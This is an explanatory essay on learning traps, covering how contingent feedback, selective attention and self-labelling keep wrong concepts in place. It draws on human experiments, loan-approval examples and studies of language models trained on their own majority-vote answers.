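In 2001, the organisation theorists Jerker Denrell and James March described the hot stove effect, in which one bad experience with a usually good option makes a person avoid it and so never discover its real quality. Rich and Gureckis (2015), in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, give the example of a good weekly lecture series that happens to be boring on someone's first visit. If four talks in five are good, and people stop attending after their first boring one, only about 11% will still be there after ten weeks (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). The opposite error tends to correct itself, because someone who hears a rare good talk in a dull series comes back and soon finds out what the others are like. People are therefore more likely to keep a false belief that something is bad than a false belief that it is good.

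Rich and Gureckis acknowledge that this simple version has been surprisingly hard to produce in the laboratory. The results may also depend on the kind of reward. *The road not taken* (2026) reports signs of a lasting bias when the reward was escaping an unpleasant event that participants expected, but none when the reward was money.

Every bee of a given type has the same effect in the bee game, so bad luck plays no part. Rich and Gureckis attribute the trap to selective attention. After a few stings, a player concentrates on the feature that seems to matter and stops noticing the others. Spotted bees with and without antennae then look like a single kind, and the player avoids them all because some of them sting.

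They tested this explanation in 2015 by simulating learners with ALCOVE, a model of human category learning that stores examples and adjusts how much attention each feature gets. When the simulated learners got feedback only after approaching a bee, they went on avoiding some friendly bees indefinitely. They almost escaped this trap when the researchers stopped attention from shifting between features, but they learned more slowly. Another group got feedback on the same proportion of trials, picked at random, and developed no lasting bias. The trap therefore came from which outcomes the learners saw rather than from too little feedback. When feedback came on every trial, learners without selective attention did poorly.

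Eye movements fit this account. *The role of attentional processes in the emergence and prevention of learning traps* describes two experiments, with 324 participants in total, that tracked where people looked as they learned. Those who fell into the trap narrowed their gaze to one feature. Changing how conspicuous the features were also affected how many people were trapped, which is evidence that attention is a cause of the trap.

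### When the early losses point to one feature

The trap begins with an ambiguous sting, so the order of the first few bees should affect who falls into it. Liu, Newell and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Examining the Relationship Between Early Experience, Selective Attention, and the Formation of Learning Traps* with six groups of 75 to 80 people. They used three features, two of them relevant, and the same payoffs of +1 and −3. Participants completed 96 learning trials, then 16 test trials without feedback.

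Three groups received full feedback and three received contingent feedback. Within each set, the groups differed in the order of the first 24 bees:

- In the baseline order, the types came in random order within each block of trials.
- In the order meant to promote the trap, the first 18 bees were either striped, and friendly, or spotted with antennae, and dangerous. "Avoid spots" was therefore right every time. Six spotted bees without antennae then appeared in a row. (The actual features varied between participants.)
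- In the order meant to prevent the trap, all three friendly types appeared before the first dangerous bee.

Liu and colleagues classed a participant as following a rule if at least 15 of their 16 test choices matched it.

| Feedback | Order of the first bees | Intended concept | One-feature rule | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Baseline | 72% | 5.3% | 22.7% |
| Full | Meant to promote the trap | 72% | 8% | 20% |
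| Full | Meant to prevent the trap | 83.8% | 3.7% | 12.5% |
| Contingent | Baseline | 48% | 21.3% | 30.7% |
| Contingent | Meant to promote the trap | 40% | 42.7% | 17.3% |
| Contingent | Meant to prevent the trap | 54% | 28.9% | 17.1% |

The misleading start had little lasting effect with full feedback, but with contingent feedback it doubled the number of trapped participants from 16 of 75 to 32 of 75. The six informative bees that followed came too late for many of them, presumably because they had already begun to avoid anything with the suspect feature.

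In these experiments, leading people into the trap was easier than keeping them out of it. The preventive order left 22 of 76 people trapped, slightly more than the baseline order, though the difference could be chance. The share of people following neither rule fell by almost half, so the orderly start may only have helped people settle on a rule, right or wrong. In a repeat with abstract shapes, the preventive order reduced one-feature rules but did not make the intended concept more common. A third version, with more dangerous bees early on, also left the intended concept about as common as at baseline.

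Based on the payoffs, trapped participants should have lost 0.25 points a trial, or 24 points over 96 trials, and their actual loss was close to that. Under contingent feedback, people who mostly used the intended concept finished with an average of 123 points, and those who mostly used a one-feature rule averaged 97.8. People who followed neither rule did worst, averaging 84.6, so a trapped learner may do well compared with others who are still searching.

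### Mistakes that the learner can see

In *Can losses help attenuate learning traps?*, Li, Gureckis and Hayes (2021) reversed the payoffs. Approaching three of the four types now lost 1 point, and approaching the fourth earned 3. The intended concept still earned an average of 0.75 points a trial (3 / 4). A one-feature rule still earned 0.5, because it led people to approach the rewarding type and one losing type, (3 − 1) / 4. With contingent feedback and the original payoffs, 39.1% of participants were trapped at the test. With the reversed payoffs, the odds of using the intended concept instead of a one-feature rule were about eight times as high. In a second experiment, the researchers told people how common gains and losses were, and losses still reduced the trap.

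Li and colleagues suggest that losses make people pay more attention, but reversing the payoffs also changed which mistakes people could see. With the original payoffs, a player using a one-feature rule mistakenly avoids some friendly bees and gets no feedback on those mistakes. With the reversed payoffs, a player using the same kind of rule mistakenly approaches bees they should avoid and loses a point each time. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations, though visible mistakes could account for the result even if losses have no special effect on attention.

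### Watching someone else

People learning alone seldom escape the trap, even with more time. *Learning traps lead to change blindness in dynamic environments* reports that trapped learners rarely noticed when the researchers later changed which features mattered, even after a warning to expect changes. Outside the laboratory, however, people can watch others. A trapped player who sees somebody approach spotted bees has a reason to approach one too.

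Budiono and colleagues had people play the game alone for 64 learning trials and a test, then continue while seeing a partner's choices but not the results. They raised the penalty for a sting to 5 points. In their first experiment, the partners were other participants. Only seven trapped players happened to get a partner with the intended concept, and one of them escaped.

The researchers then replaced the partners with programs that followed a fixed rule. None of the 19 trapped players who continued alone learned the intended concept, but about a third of the 25 who watched a partner use it did. A partner using the other one-feature rule ("avoid antennae") could have helped as much, because it also approaches the spotted bees that a trapped player avoids. Yet fewer than 10% of the 24 people who watched such a partner escaped. They may have thought the partner incompetent because it also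 avoided striped bees they knew to be friendly.

In a final experiment, players read a description of their partner's rule before watching. This freed 80% of the 25 trapped players whose partner had the intended concept, and over 30% of the 32 whose partner had the other one-feature rule. Some of the 80% may have copied the rule without testing it. Some players certainly copied, because more than 15% of those who read about the other one-feature rule adopted it, even though it is also a trap.

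Hayes, Young and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Learning Traps Through Social Learning*, found a larger effect when participants watched 32 choices by a supposed earlier player without making their own choices in between. Nearly 40% of trapped people escaped after watching a player who used the intended concept, and about 30% after watching one who used the other one-feature rule. Hayes and colleagues suspect that an uninterrupted series of choices makes the other player's rule easier to work out. The remedy depends on watching someone who doesn't share the error. When the other player used the same wrong rule as the participant, 93.3% of participants in the first experiment still held it at the end.

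### Are children less easily trapped?

Young children try things that adults avoid, which should protect them from a trap that depends on avoidance. In *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults in an approach-avoid task*, Liquin and Gopnik (2022) replaced the bees with patterned blocks that did or didn't activate a machine. Participants gained one star or sticker when a block they put on the machine worked and lost two when it didn't. Three of the four kinds of block worked, as with the friendly bees. After 16 blocks, 10% of 42 adults had learned the intended concept and 69% had a one-feature rule.

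A later study compared 45 adults with 64 children aged four to seven, under the same rules. The children, especially the youngest, were more likely to learn the intended concept. Before seeing each of the first four results, participants guessed whether the block would work. Children and adults made similar guesses but acted on them differently. When they expected to lose by trying a block, four- and five-year-olds still tried it about 76% of the time, six- and seven-year-olds about 29%, and adults about 6%.

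Liquin and Gopnik then chose which blocks participants saw, to separate the effect of the evidence from the effect of age. Some participants saw all four kinds on the machine, as a typical child would. Others saw only three, as a typical adult would, so they had no example that could distinguish a one-feature rule from the intended concept.

| Participants | Learned the intended concept after seeing all four kinds | After seeing three kinds |
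|---|---|---|
| Children aged four and five | 59% | 16% |
| Adults | 43% | 6% |

The evidence made a large difference in both groups, and the remaining difference between ages was not statistically reliable. Children seem to avoid the trap mostly because they are willing to give something up to get information. Adults who received the same information without giving anything up also learned more.

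In the direct comparison, this willingness left the youngest children with an average of 8.75 stickers, while adults finished with 11.16 stars. The children's advantage was not reliable when researchers asked about blocks of a new colour, so many children may have remembered particular blocks without forming a general rule.

Broader attention may help children too. Liu and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Blanco, Turner and Sloutsky in which the features that mattered changed without warning. Children, who spread their attention widely early in the task, were less likely than adults to miss the change. But children aren't better in general at working out how an environment is organised. *Structure Inference in Complex Environments Improves From Childhood to Adulthood* (Harhen, Budiono and colleagues, 2026) reports that adults did this better than children in a foraging task.

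### Tests that a rule is bound to pass

People can also miss the evidence against a rule when they can test it without penalty. In *On the Failure to Eliminate Hypotheses in a Conceptual Task* (1960), the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 students that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a rule he had in mind. They could propose other sets of three numbers, and he told them whether each one fitted. A student who guessed "even numbers going up by two" might try 8-10-12 and 20-22-24, get a yes each time, and announce the guess with confidence. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Only six students found it without first announcing a wrong one.

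The student's guess, "even numbers going up by two", was narrower than the real rule, "increasing order". Every set that fits the guess also fits the rule, so testing only sets that fit the guess could never reveal the error. The student needed to test a set such as 1-2-3, which fits the rule but not the guess.

In *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (1987), Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha defended the method students used in Wason's task, which writers often cite as proof that people look for confirmation instead of truth. The students tried cases that should fit the rule if their guess was right. Klayman and Ha called this positive testing and argued that its value depends on how the guess relates to the real rule. Suppose a student guesses "increasing order" when the real rule is "even numbers going up by two". Positive tests such as 1-5-9 quickly reveal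 the error, because they fit the guess but break the rule. Negative tests such as 6-4-2 can't reveal it, because any sequence that breaks the guess also breaks the rule.

Positive testing is often the better choice when people are looking for something rare. Suppose that 10 of 100 sites contain ore, and a geologist's rule selects 10 sites, 5 of which contain ore. Drilling at a selected site reveals an error 5 times in 10. Drilling at any other site reveals one 5 times in 90, so the positive test is nine times as likely to expose a mistake. Drilling at selected sites is also how the geologist finds ore.

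In the bee game, the guess "striped bees are friendly" is true but too narrow, because it leaves out the friendly bees with spots. Someone who approaches only striped bees is running positive tests of that guess and always gets a yes, like the student who tries 8-10-12. Wason's students could have tried 1-2-3 without a penalty, but a beekeeper who approaches a bee without stripes risks a sting.

### Feedback that people don't use

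A wrong concept can also last when people get feedback after every decision, whatever they choose. In *Mental Models and Learning*, Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2022) gave students 200 rounds of practice on a problem that many people get wrong. Out of 100 projects, 15 are successes, and a test gives the right result for 80% of successes and 80% of failures. The students had to say how likely a randomly chosen project was to be a success, given its test result. Of the 15 successes, 12 test positive, and so do 17 of the 85 failures, so a project that tests positive has a 12 in 29, or 41%, chance of being a success. At the start, 56% of the students who knew these figures ignored the 15% and gave the test's reliability, answering 80% after a positive result and 20% after a negative one.

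After each round, the students saw the test result and whether the project had succeeded, and a record of all earlier rounds stayed on the screen. Over 200 rounds, a student would see about 58 positive tests, of which about 24 (41%) would be successes, compared with about 46 if the success rate were 80%. Even so, the average answer after a positive test fell only from 64% to 54%. A second group wasn't told the 15% or the 80% and had only the outcomes to learn from. Their average ended at 46%, closer to the correct 41%.

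Further experiments examined why having the numbers hindered learning. When researchers told students after the first round that their answer was wrong, the average answer after 200 rounds was 42%. When students could lock in their answer at any time and skip the remaining feedback, only half of those with the numbers chose to see more than 20 rounds, compared with 94% of those without. When researchers summarised the outcomes in a simple table, the average answer for those with the numbers fell to 44%. People who thought they could calculate the answer were too confident and paid too little attention to the results. Esponda and colleagues estimate that these two problems mattered about equally.

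The students' answers had no effect on which outcomes they saw, so this isn't a learning trap in the sense used so far. Esponda and colleagues cite a study of a related failure outside the laboratory, among Indonesian seaweed farmers. The farmers had plenty of evidence that the size of their pods mattered but never examined it in a way that would have shown them this.

### From a short game to a belief held for years

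Laboratory games can establish causes because researchers randomly assign the kind of feedback each person gets. The difference between 5.3% and 21.3% in Liu and colleagues' baseline groups is good evidence that contingent feedback creates traps. The games are weaker evidence of how common traps are outside the laboratory. Even in the laboratory, the share of people trapped in the original kind of game ranges from about 21% to about half, depending on details such as the number of features and the size of the penalty.

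These results also cannot establish that the same mechanism keeps a belief in place for decades. Liu and colleagues' task was short, with a bonus of at most £1.34, and they told participants that the features predicted the bees perfectly and would go on doing so. Participants' friendships and self-respect did not depend on what they believed about the bees. In daily life, a person who avoids something may still encounter it by accident or hear about it from friends, which should weaken traps. On the other hand, experience is usually noisy, so one good encounter is much weaker evidence than it is in the game, and a bad one may do far more harm than the loss of 3 points.

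A stable habit may not come from a false belief. In *Discussion of "Limits of Learning"* (2025), the economist Pedro Bordalo points out that many people keep buying Coke or Pepsi even as the relative prices change, although they know both drinks well. Advertisements have the largest effect on people who already buy a brand often, which suggests that they work more as reminders than as information. An observer who saw only the purchases might mistake this habit for a learning trap. To identify a real trap, the observer needs evidence that the person avoids the disagreement cases and that their belief changes when they encounter some.

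### Loans that the bank never makes

Automated systems face contingent feedback when people see outcomes only for the cases a system accepts. A bank finds out whether an applicant repays a loan only if it grants one, and a court finds out whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this the selective labels problem in a 2017 paper on evaluating such predictions. Rich and Gureckis make the same point about employers, who may screen out good applicants by relying on too few features of their applications.

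Suppose a bank receives 1,000 loan applications a month. Half the applicants have irregular incomes, half have short credit histories, and the four possible combinations are equally common. Only the 250 applicants with both will default. As in the bee game, a repaid loan earns 1 unit and a default costs 3. If the bank's model has learned to reject everyone with an irregular income, the bank accepts 500 people, all of whom repay. With the intended concept, it would accept 750, who would also all repay. The wrong concept costs the bank 250 units a month, but the bank can't tell the two rules apart by their default rates because both are zero.

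After a year the bank has 6,000 records of repaid loans, none from an applicant with an irregular income. Retraining the model on those records gives it no evidence against its rule. If the model instead accepted too many applicants, defaults would soon reveal the error. As with the hot stove effect, the feedback corrects too much leniency much more reliably than too much caution.

The bank could have avoided this, even with fewer records, if it had also made loans to a small random sample of the applicants it rejected. In Rich and Gureckis's simulations, learners that saw the outcomes of randomly chosen cases escaped the trap. A language model in RLHF has a milder form of the problem. It gets scores only for responses it writes, but it chooses its words partly at random, so it sometimes tries an unusual response. This happens less often as training makes its usual responses more probable.

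Some lenders try to fill the gap in their records by estimating what rejected applicants would have done. If the bank in this example took those estimates from its own model, it would record 500 defaults a month that never happened. People may do something similar, as Rich and Gureckis mention experiments suggesting that, when no feedback arrives, people remember the outcome they expected as though it had occurred.

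## Unlabelled examples and the learner's own confidence

Self-labelling means treating one's own guesses about unlabelled examples as if they were correct labels, as a bank does when it fills gaps in its records with its own model's estimates. Machine-learning researchers call this pseudo-labelling or self-training, and they do it on purpose because labels are expensive and unlabelled examples are plentiful. People seem to do it without meaning to. Self-labelling can strengthen a wrong concept even in a learner who meets examples of every kind, whereas a learning trap depends on the learner avoiding certain examples.

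### How self-labelling works

The usual algorithm has five steps:

1. Learn a rule from the labelled examples.
2. Use the rule to guess the labels of the unlabelled examples.
3. Keep the guesses that the rule makes with high confidence and set the others aside.
4. Learn a new rule from the labelled examples and the kept guesses together.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when the guesses no longer change.

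The mushroom picker from the earlier example takes one lesson and then walks alone through a forest. Suppose that edible mushrooms there have caps narrower than 5 cm and poisonous ones have wider caps (no rule this simple is safe for real mushrooms). The teacher shows the picker one edible mushroom with a 4 cm cap and one poisonous one with a 6 cm cap. The picker averages the widths for each kind and puts the boundary halfway between the averages, at 5 cm, which is correct.

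In the forest the picker finds 60 poisonous mushrooms, 30 with 5.5 cm caps and 30 with 10 cm caps. The picker's rule identifies all 60 as poisonous. The picker then follows the algorithm, keeping only guesses about mushrooms at least 1 cm from the boundary.

| Round | Boundary at the start | Guess about the 5.5 cm caps | Guess about the 10 cm caps | Boundary at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 cm | Poisonous, but too close to keep | Poisonous, kept | 6.94 cm |
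| 2 | 6.94 cm | Edible, kept | Poisonous, kept | 7.66 cm |
| 3 | 7.66 cm | Edible, kept | Poisonous, kept | 7.66 cm |

In the first round, the 10 cm caps raise the average for poisonous mushrooms from 6 cm to 9.87 cm, which raises the boundary to 6.94 cm. The 5.5 cm caps now lie well inside the edible range, so the picker counts them as edible and the boundary rises again. Later rounds change neither the labels nor the boundary. The picker now gets half the mushrooms wrong and would also call the teacher's 6 cm specimen edible. The confidence filter made things worse because it excluded the 5.5 cm caps while the guesses about them were right and admitted them once the guesses were wrong.

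The same procedure can also correct an error. Suppose the teacher had shown caps of 4.5 cm and 6.5 cm, which would put the first boundary at 5.5 cm, half a centimetre too high. If the forest contained 30 mushrooms with 3 cm caps and 30 with 7 cm caps, one round would move the boundary to 5.02 cm. In both forests the boundary moves towards the gap between two clusters. Self-labelling helps when the boundary of the intended concept lies in that gap, a condition researchers call the cluster assumption.

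Bröker, Holt and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying unsupervised learning*, point out that this assumption is hard to check in practice. They suggest that much of the success of machine learning with unlabelled data may come from how researchers prepare the data. Removing difficult examples makes the clusters more distinct, so the assumption holds better in the experiment than it would elsewhere. They also suspect that researchers under-report cases where unlabelled data made a system worse.

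### People's boundaries move too

In *Humans Perform Semi-Supervised Classification Too*, Zhu, Rogers and colleagues (2007) put 22 people in much the same position as the mushroom picker. They taught participants one example from each of two categories, using unfamiliar shapes that varied along a single scale, and then asked them to classify many more shapes without feedback. Some of the same researchers give the details in *Cognitive Models of Test-Item Effects in Human Category Learning* (Zhu, Gibson and colleagues, 2010). The two taught shapes lay at −1 and 1 on the scale, and participants saw each ten times. Most of the 795 unlabelled shapes came from two clusters, with the gap between them at −0.43 for 12 participants and at 0.43 for the other 10.

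Over the first 50 unlabelled shapes, the two groups put the boundary in the same place. By the last 50, their boundaries had moved in opposite directions, and the two groups' majority answers were opposite for shapes between −0.07 and 0.50.

In a second experiment, from 2010, everyone classified the same unlabelled shapes and only the order differed. Forty students learned the two shapes at the ends of a scale from −2 to 2, then classified 81 evenly spaced shapes. Half the students went from left to right and half from right to left. Four of the 20 who started on the left put the shape at −0.5 in the right-hand category, compared with 15 of the 20 who started on the right. Zhu and colleagues propose that people treat each of their own guesses as a training label. Someone who starts on the left makes many easy guesses of "left", and these would extend the left-hand category. Part of the effect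 may come from people repeating their last answer out of habit, since each shape looked almost the same as the one before.

In *Can semi-supervised learning explain incorrect beliefs about categories?*, Kalish, Rogers and colleagues (2011) looked at whether unlabelled examples also change other beliefs about categories. In three experiments with 88 participants, people were taught briefly and then made many decisions without feedback. The unlabelled examples moved the boundary people drew between categories towards the middle of the range and towards the gap between clusters. They also changed which examples people thought most typical of each category and how people remembered the examples they had been taught. A learner whose memory has changed in this way can't reliably check a new belief against the original lesson.

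The third experiment produced what Kalish and colleagues call a false-consensus effect. After classifying unlabelled examples, participants who had been taught very differently agreed closely about category boundaries and typical examples. If learners have all practised on the same unlabelled examples, their agreement is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

A moved boundary isn't always an error, because an invented shape belongs only to the category the experimenter assigns it. The error is clearest when learners contradict what they were taught. Gibson, Rogers and colleagues (2015), in *What causes category-shifting in human semi-supervised learning?*, describe a 2012 study by Kalish, Kim and Young in which most participants ended up misclassifying the item they had been taught, as the mushroom picker did with the 6 cm cap.

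Gibson and colleagues also tested whether people were using a simpler strategy, such as keeping the two categories in the proportions they had seen during teaching. They gave 49 students 50 labelled patterns and 300 unlabelled ones, drawn from distributions chosen so that different strategies would lead to different boundaries. A standard algorithm that fits two clusters to the data, without holding the proportions fixed, best matched 71% of the students. It predicted only about 70% of their answers on average, so it describes human behaviour only roughly.

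### How much an unlabelled example counts

Estimates of the effect's strength vary widely. In *Estimating the strength of unlabeled information during semi-supervised learning*, Lake and McClelland (2011) showed 40 people horizontal lines of different lengths and gave feedback on about a quarter of the trials, mixed in among the other trials. They estimated that an unlabelled line had 73% as much influence as a labelled one, with a plausible range from 41% to 100%. The figure for the 2007 experiment was only about 5%. Lake and McClelland suggest that the estimates may differ because all the labels came first in the earlier experiment, or because a much smaller proportion of its examples were labelled.

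Unlabelled examples can matter even if each carries only 5% of the weight of a labelled one. At that rate, the 795 unlabelled shapes in the 2007 experiment carried as much weight as about 40 labelled ones, twice as many as participants had received.

Other experiments found no effect. In 2009, Vandist and colleagues had people classify striped patterns, which required combining the angle and spacing of the stripes. Participants who saw extra unlabelled patterns learned no faster than those who did an unrelated task in between. Lake and McClelland note that the unlabelled patterns came from the same distribution as the labelled ones, so they offered little new information. That explanation doesn't fit McDonnell, Jew and Gureckis (2012), *Sparse category labels obstruct generalization of category membership*, where the labelled and unlabelled items suggested different ways of dividing up the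 categories. Participants still seemed to pay little attention to the unlabelled items when labelled ones were present.

Selective attention may explain some of these results. Rogers, Kalish and colleagues (2010), in *Semi-supervised learning is observed in a speeded but not an unspeeded 2D*, showed people circles crossed by a line. Size determined the category, but most people tended to sort by the angle of the line. Every participant saw 32 labelled circles. One group also saw 400 unlabelled circles, with a clear gap in size between small and large, while the other did an unrelated button-pressing task between the labelled circles. With unlimited time, 13 of 25 people learned the rule with the unlabelled circles and 12 of 25 without them. In a second experiment with a 600-millisecond deadline, 13 people learned it with the unlabelled circles and 8 without them, and average accuracy was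 reliably higher in the group that saw them.

Rogers and colleagues suggest that people with enough time concentrate on one feature and ignore the other. Someone who attends only to the angle of the line never notices the gap in sizes. A deadline leaves people less time to do this, so they take in more information about the other feature. With 25 people in each group, these experiments could easily have missed a small effect, but the explanation is consistent with the evidence on attention from the bee game.

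In *The relevance of labels in semi-supervised learning depends on category structure*, Vong, Perfors and Navarro (2014) asked 504 people to sort 16 rectangles, a few of which were labelled, into as many groups as they liked. When the rectangles formed three distinct clusters, most people made three groups regardless of the labels. When the clusters were hard to tell apart, the labels strongly influenced how people sorted. Together, these studies suggest that unlabelled examples change people's concepts mainly when the examples form clusters that people notice.

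### Practising the wrong rule

The unlabelled examples discussed so far moved a boundary along a feature that people were already using. A learner who has picked the wrong feature has a different problem. Most people who aren't farmers tell sheep from goats by the wool, which works for most animals but fails on woolly goats. The tail is a better guide, because goats hold their tails up and sheep can't. Someone can see hundreds of sheep and goats without noticing this difference.

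Bröker, Love and Dayan (2022), in *When unsupervised training benefits category learning*, recreated this problem in the laboratory. Their artificial objects had a conspicuous body shape, which was the spurious feature, and small attachments that determined the category. In each block of 16 objects, the two features indicated the same category for 10 objects and different categories for the other 6. Participants received feedback for three blocks and then classified seven more blocks without it.

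By the end, 27% of the 156 participants analysed were following the attachments and 27% were following the body shape. The other 46% showed no clear rule. After feedback stopped, those using the attachments kept improving on both types of object. Those using the body shape improved on the ordinary objects but got worse on the disagreement cases, so practice made them more consistent in applying the wrong concept.

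The researchers sorted people into these groups by their final answers, which guarantees some of the difference between the groups, but the groups already differed while they were still getting feedback. In another group, which received feedback throughout, at most 6% ended up following the body shape. That comparison is rough because the researchers recruited the groups at different times and the success rate with full feedback ranged from 34% to 74% across samples. In simulations of the task, two quite different models of learning that both used self-labelling produced the same pattern of improvement and decline.

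The effect of practice without feedback therefore depends on what the learner already believes. In their 2024 review, Bröker and colleagues found the same pattern in several other fields. In one study of language learning, practice with regular plurals made younger children worse at irregular plurals but helped older children, who already knew more of the irregular ones. In another study, people learning a movement got worse if feedback stopped while they were still making large errors, but kept or improved the skill if feedback stopped later. Radiologists also often work without feedback after their training, because they never find out whether a diagnosis was correct. The review cites research in which experience alone did not reliably indicate expertise.

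### Why confidence is a poor filter

Step 3 of the algorithm relies on confident guesses being more likely to be right. This is often true on average, but a learner with a wrong concept can be just as confident about the disagreement cases as about the rest. For example, a network that classifies birds by background may confidently label a gull in a wood as a land bird. A confidence filter removes examples that are difficult under the learner's current rule, which may not be the ones the rule gets wrong.

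The Bayesian learner that favoured the background rule by 4.1 bits after 100 labelled photographs needed only two more correctly labelled disagreement cases to reverse that preference. If it instead labels 100 new photographs itself and counts the guesses as evidence, it gets all five new disagreement cases wrong. Each adds 3.17 bits to the background rule's lead, which returns to 20 bits. The learner now needs seven more correctly labelled disagreement cases, or about 140 labelled photographs instead of 40. An ideal Bayesian learner would not count its own guesses as evidence, because they contain no information that it didn't already have.

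Human certainty has a related weakness. In *Certainty Is Primarily Determined by Past Performance During Concept Learning* (2018), Martí, Mollica and colleagues asked 552 people to work out the meaning of an invented word, "daxxy", over 24 trials. The word might mean "red", "red and small" or something more complicated. On each trial, participants said whether an object was daxxy, learned whether they were right, and reported whether they were certain what the word meant.

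The researchers compared these reports with people's past scores and with the calculations of an idealised learner that weighed all the possible rules. The best predictor was the person's accuracy over the last five trials, which accounted for 58% of the variation in average certainty. Certainty should presumably reflect the idealised learner's uncertainty about which rule was correct, but that was an especially poor predictor. The idealised learner's uncertainty about which objects were daxxy was a better one. Its raw correlation with certainty was higher than that of recent accuracy, but it predicted certainty less well than recent accuracy once the analysis allowed for differences between people and between rules.

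Two further experiments tested whether this depended on feedback or on the wording of the question:

| Experiment | What participants did | Best predictor of certainty |
|---|---|---|
| First, 552 people | Classified 24 objects with feedback and rated their certainty about the rule | Accuracy on the last five trials (58% of variation) |
| Second, 577 people | Saw eight labelled objects at once, rated their certainty about the rule, then classified the same objects without feedback | Total number correct |
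| Third, 536 people | Repeated the first experiment, but rated their certainty about each answer | Accuracy on the last five trials and the current one (70%, against 61% for the best measure from the idealised learner) |

Martí and colleagues interpret the second result as evidence that people still judge their certainty by their performance when they get no feedback. But these participants rated their certainty before classifying anything, so they could not have based their ratings on how well they did. Perhaps those who understood the rule better were both more certain and more accurate. The first and third experiments are better evidence that recent success creates certainty, although they too are correlational.

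If recent success does create certainty, a wrong concept that usually gives the right answer will make people nearly as certain as the intended concept would. Someone who uses the background rule has a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of getting any five photographs in a row right. A trapped beekeeper who approaches only striped bees succeeds every time. In the first experiment, people also became more certain even though several equivalent rules fitted everything they had seen.

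### Language models trained on their own answers

Machine-learning researchers knew about the risk long before they applied self-labelling to language models. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) traces self-labelling back to image classifiers and similar systems, including work from 2004 that rewarded confident predictions and work from 2013 that trained networks on their own most confident guesses. Researchers came to call the main danger confirmation bias, after the human tendency. A network trained on its own mistakes repeats them with more confidence, which makes them more likely to pass the confidence filter in the next round.

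The problem returned with language models because developers wanted to train them on questions that came without answers. Some methods compute the reward from the model's own outputs. In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), introduced by Zuo and colleagues in 2025, a model answers the same question many times. The training procedure treats the most common final answer as correct and rewards every response that gives it. Other methods give higher rewards to responses in which the model is more confident.

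He and colleagues trained a small language model on mathematics problems, once with rewards for correct answers and once with rewards for majority answers. At first, the majority-vote model did as well as the other on three sets of test problems, and sometimes better. With further training, its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. They tried five kinds of self-generated reward with many different settings, and accuracy eventually fell in nearly all of them. Even the most stable settings failed after about 1,000 training steps.

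Rewarding the total probability of a response led to very short answers, because each extra word lowers the total. Rewarding low average uncertainty led to repetition, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict. Majority voting also failed, but more slowly.

For majority voting on a single question, let p be the share of the model's responses that give the majority answer. He et al. show that a complete update multiplies the odds, p / (1 − p), by e^(1/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the current model. Real training takes smaller steps in the same direction. If the same answer keeps winning the vote and its share grows at every step, that share approaches 100% whether or not the answer is right.

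Suppose a model gives a popular wrong answer 20% of the time and the right answer 10% of the time, and spreads the other 70% over many other wrong answers. If each update doubles the odds of the majority answer, the shares change as follows.

| Updates | Popular wrong answer | Right answer | Other wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 10% | 70% |
| 2 | 50% | 6.3% | 43.8% |
| 4 | 80% | 2.5% | 17.5% |
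| 6 | 94.1% | 0.7% | 5.1% |

After six updates, a set of 32 responses has about a 79% chance of containing no right answer. The model is then hard to correct even when given the true answer, because it rarely produces a response that would earn the reward. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is named after the stage at which a corrupted consensus begins to reinforce wrong answers. It criticises earlier work for treating false labels as a fixed problem instead of one that grows during training.

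*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) gives more direct evidence that wrong labels cause the collapse. Models trained on majority answers improved and then quickly got worse, and the majority answers were already becoming less accurate before the sharp decline. When the researchers removed the questions with wrong majority answers from training, performance stayed stable. This filtering is not a practical remedy because it requires knowing the right answers.

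### Why more votes don't help

Taking more votes may seem a natural safeguard. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two causes of a wrong majority. In one, the model usually answers correctly but an unlucky sample favours the wrong answer. In the other, the wrong answer is the one the model gives most often. For a question with two possible answers, these are the chances that the vote goes wrong:

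| Responses sampled | Each response has a 60% chance of being right | Each response has a 40% chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 5 | 32% | 68% |
| 25 | 15% | 85% |
| 101 | 2% | 98% |

More votes reduce errors from unlucky samples but make errors from a consistently wrong model more certain. The dividing line is one half, as it was for raters who follow the background. Wang and colleagues point out that a wrong answer with a decisive lead looks highly reliable, and that nobody can generally detect the error without outside information. Their training method gives less weight to questions with close votes. It matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 comparisons, but it is designed to handle unlucky samples, not a consistently wrong model.

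*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the share of wrong majorities rises sharply with question difficulty, so they are more common where help is most needed.

### When accuracy rises anyway

Training on majority answers can work for a while, partly because the right answer is often already the model's most common one, and training makes the model give it more consistently. He and colleagues trained a model separately on each of 25 mathematics problems, rewarding it for confidence. Its top answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model only became more confident in the answer it already preferred. That can still raise the score on a test that counts one response per question, because a model that gave the right answer 60% of the time may now give it almost always.

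A second reason is that a false label can produce mostly correct rewards. *TRUER* (2026) describes this effect, known as a "lucky hit". In the example with the popular wrong answer, the training procedure marks that answer as right, but 70% of the rewards are correct at the start because 70% of responses give some other wrong answer and earn nothing. As the popular answer becomes more common, the share of correct rewards falls to about 5% after six updates.

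Improvement can also carry over from one problem to another. He and colleagues trained a model, one problem at a time, on six problems for which the response with the highest reward was mostly wrong. On two problems outside the training set, the model changed from wrong answers to right ones. Training had already led to the right answer on these two problems in the earlier experiment, so they were favourable cases. Still, the result shows that training on wrong answers need not make a model worse everywhere. According to He and colleagues, training on a small set of problems can also avoid the collapse, even when all the initial majority answers are wrong, because it changes the model less.

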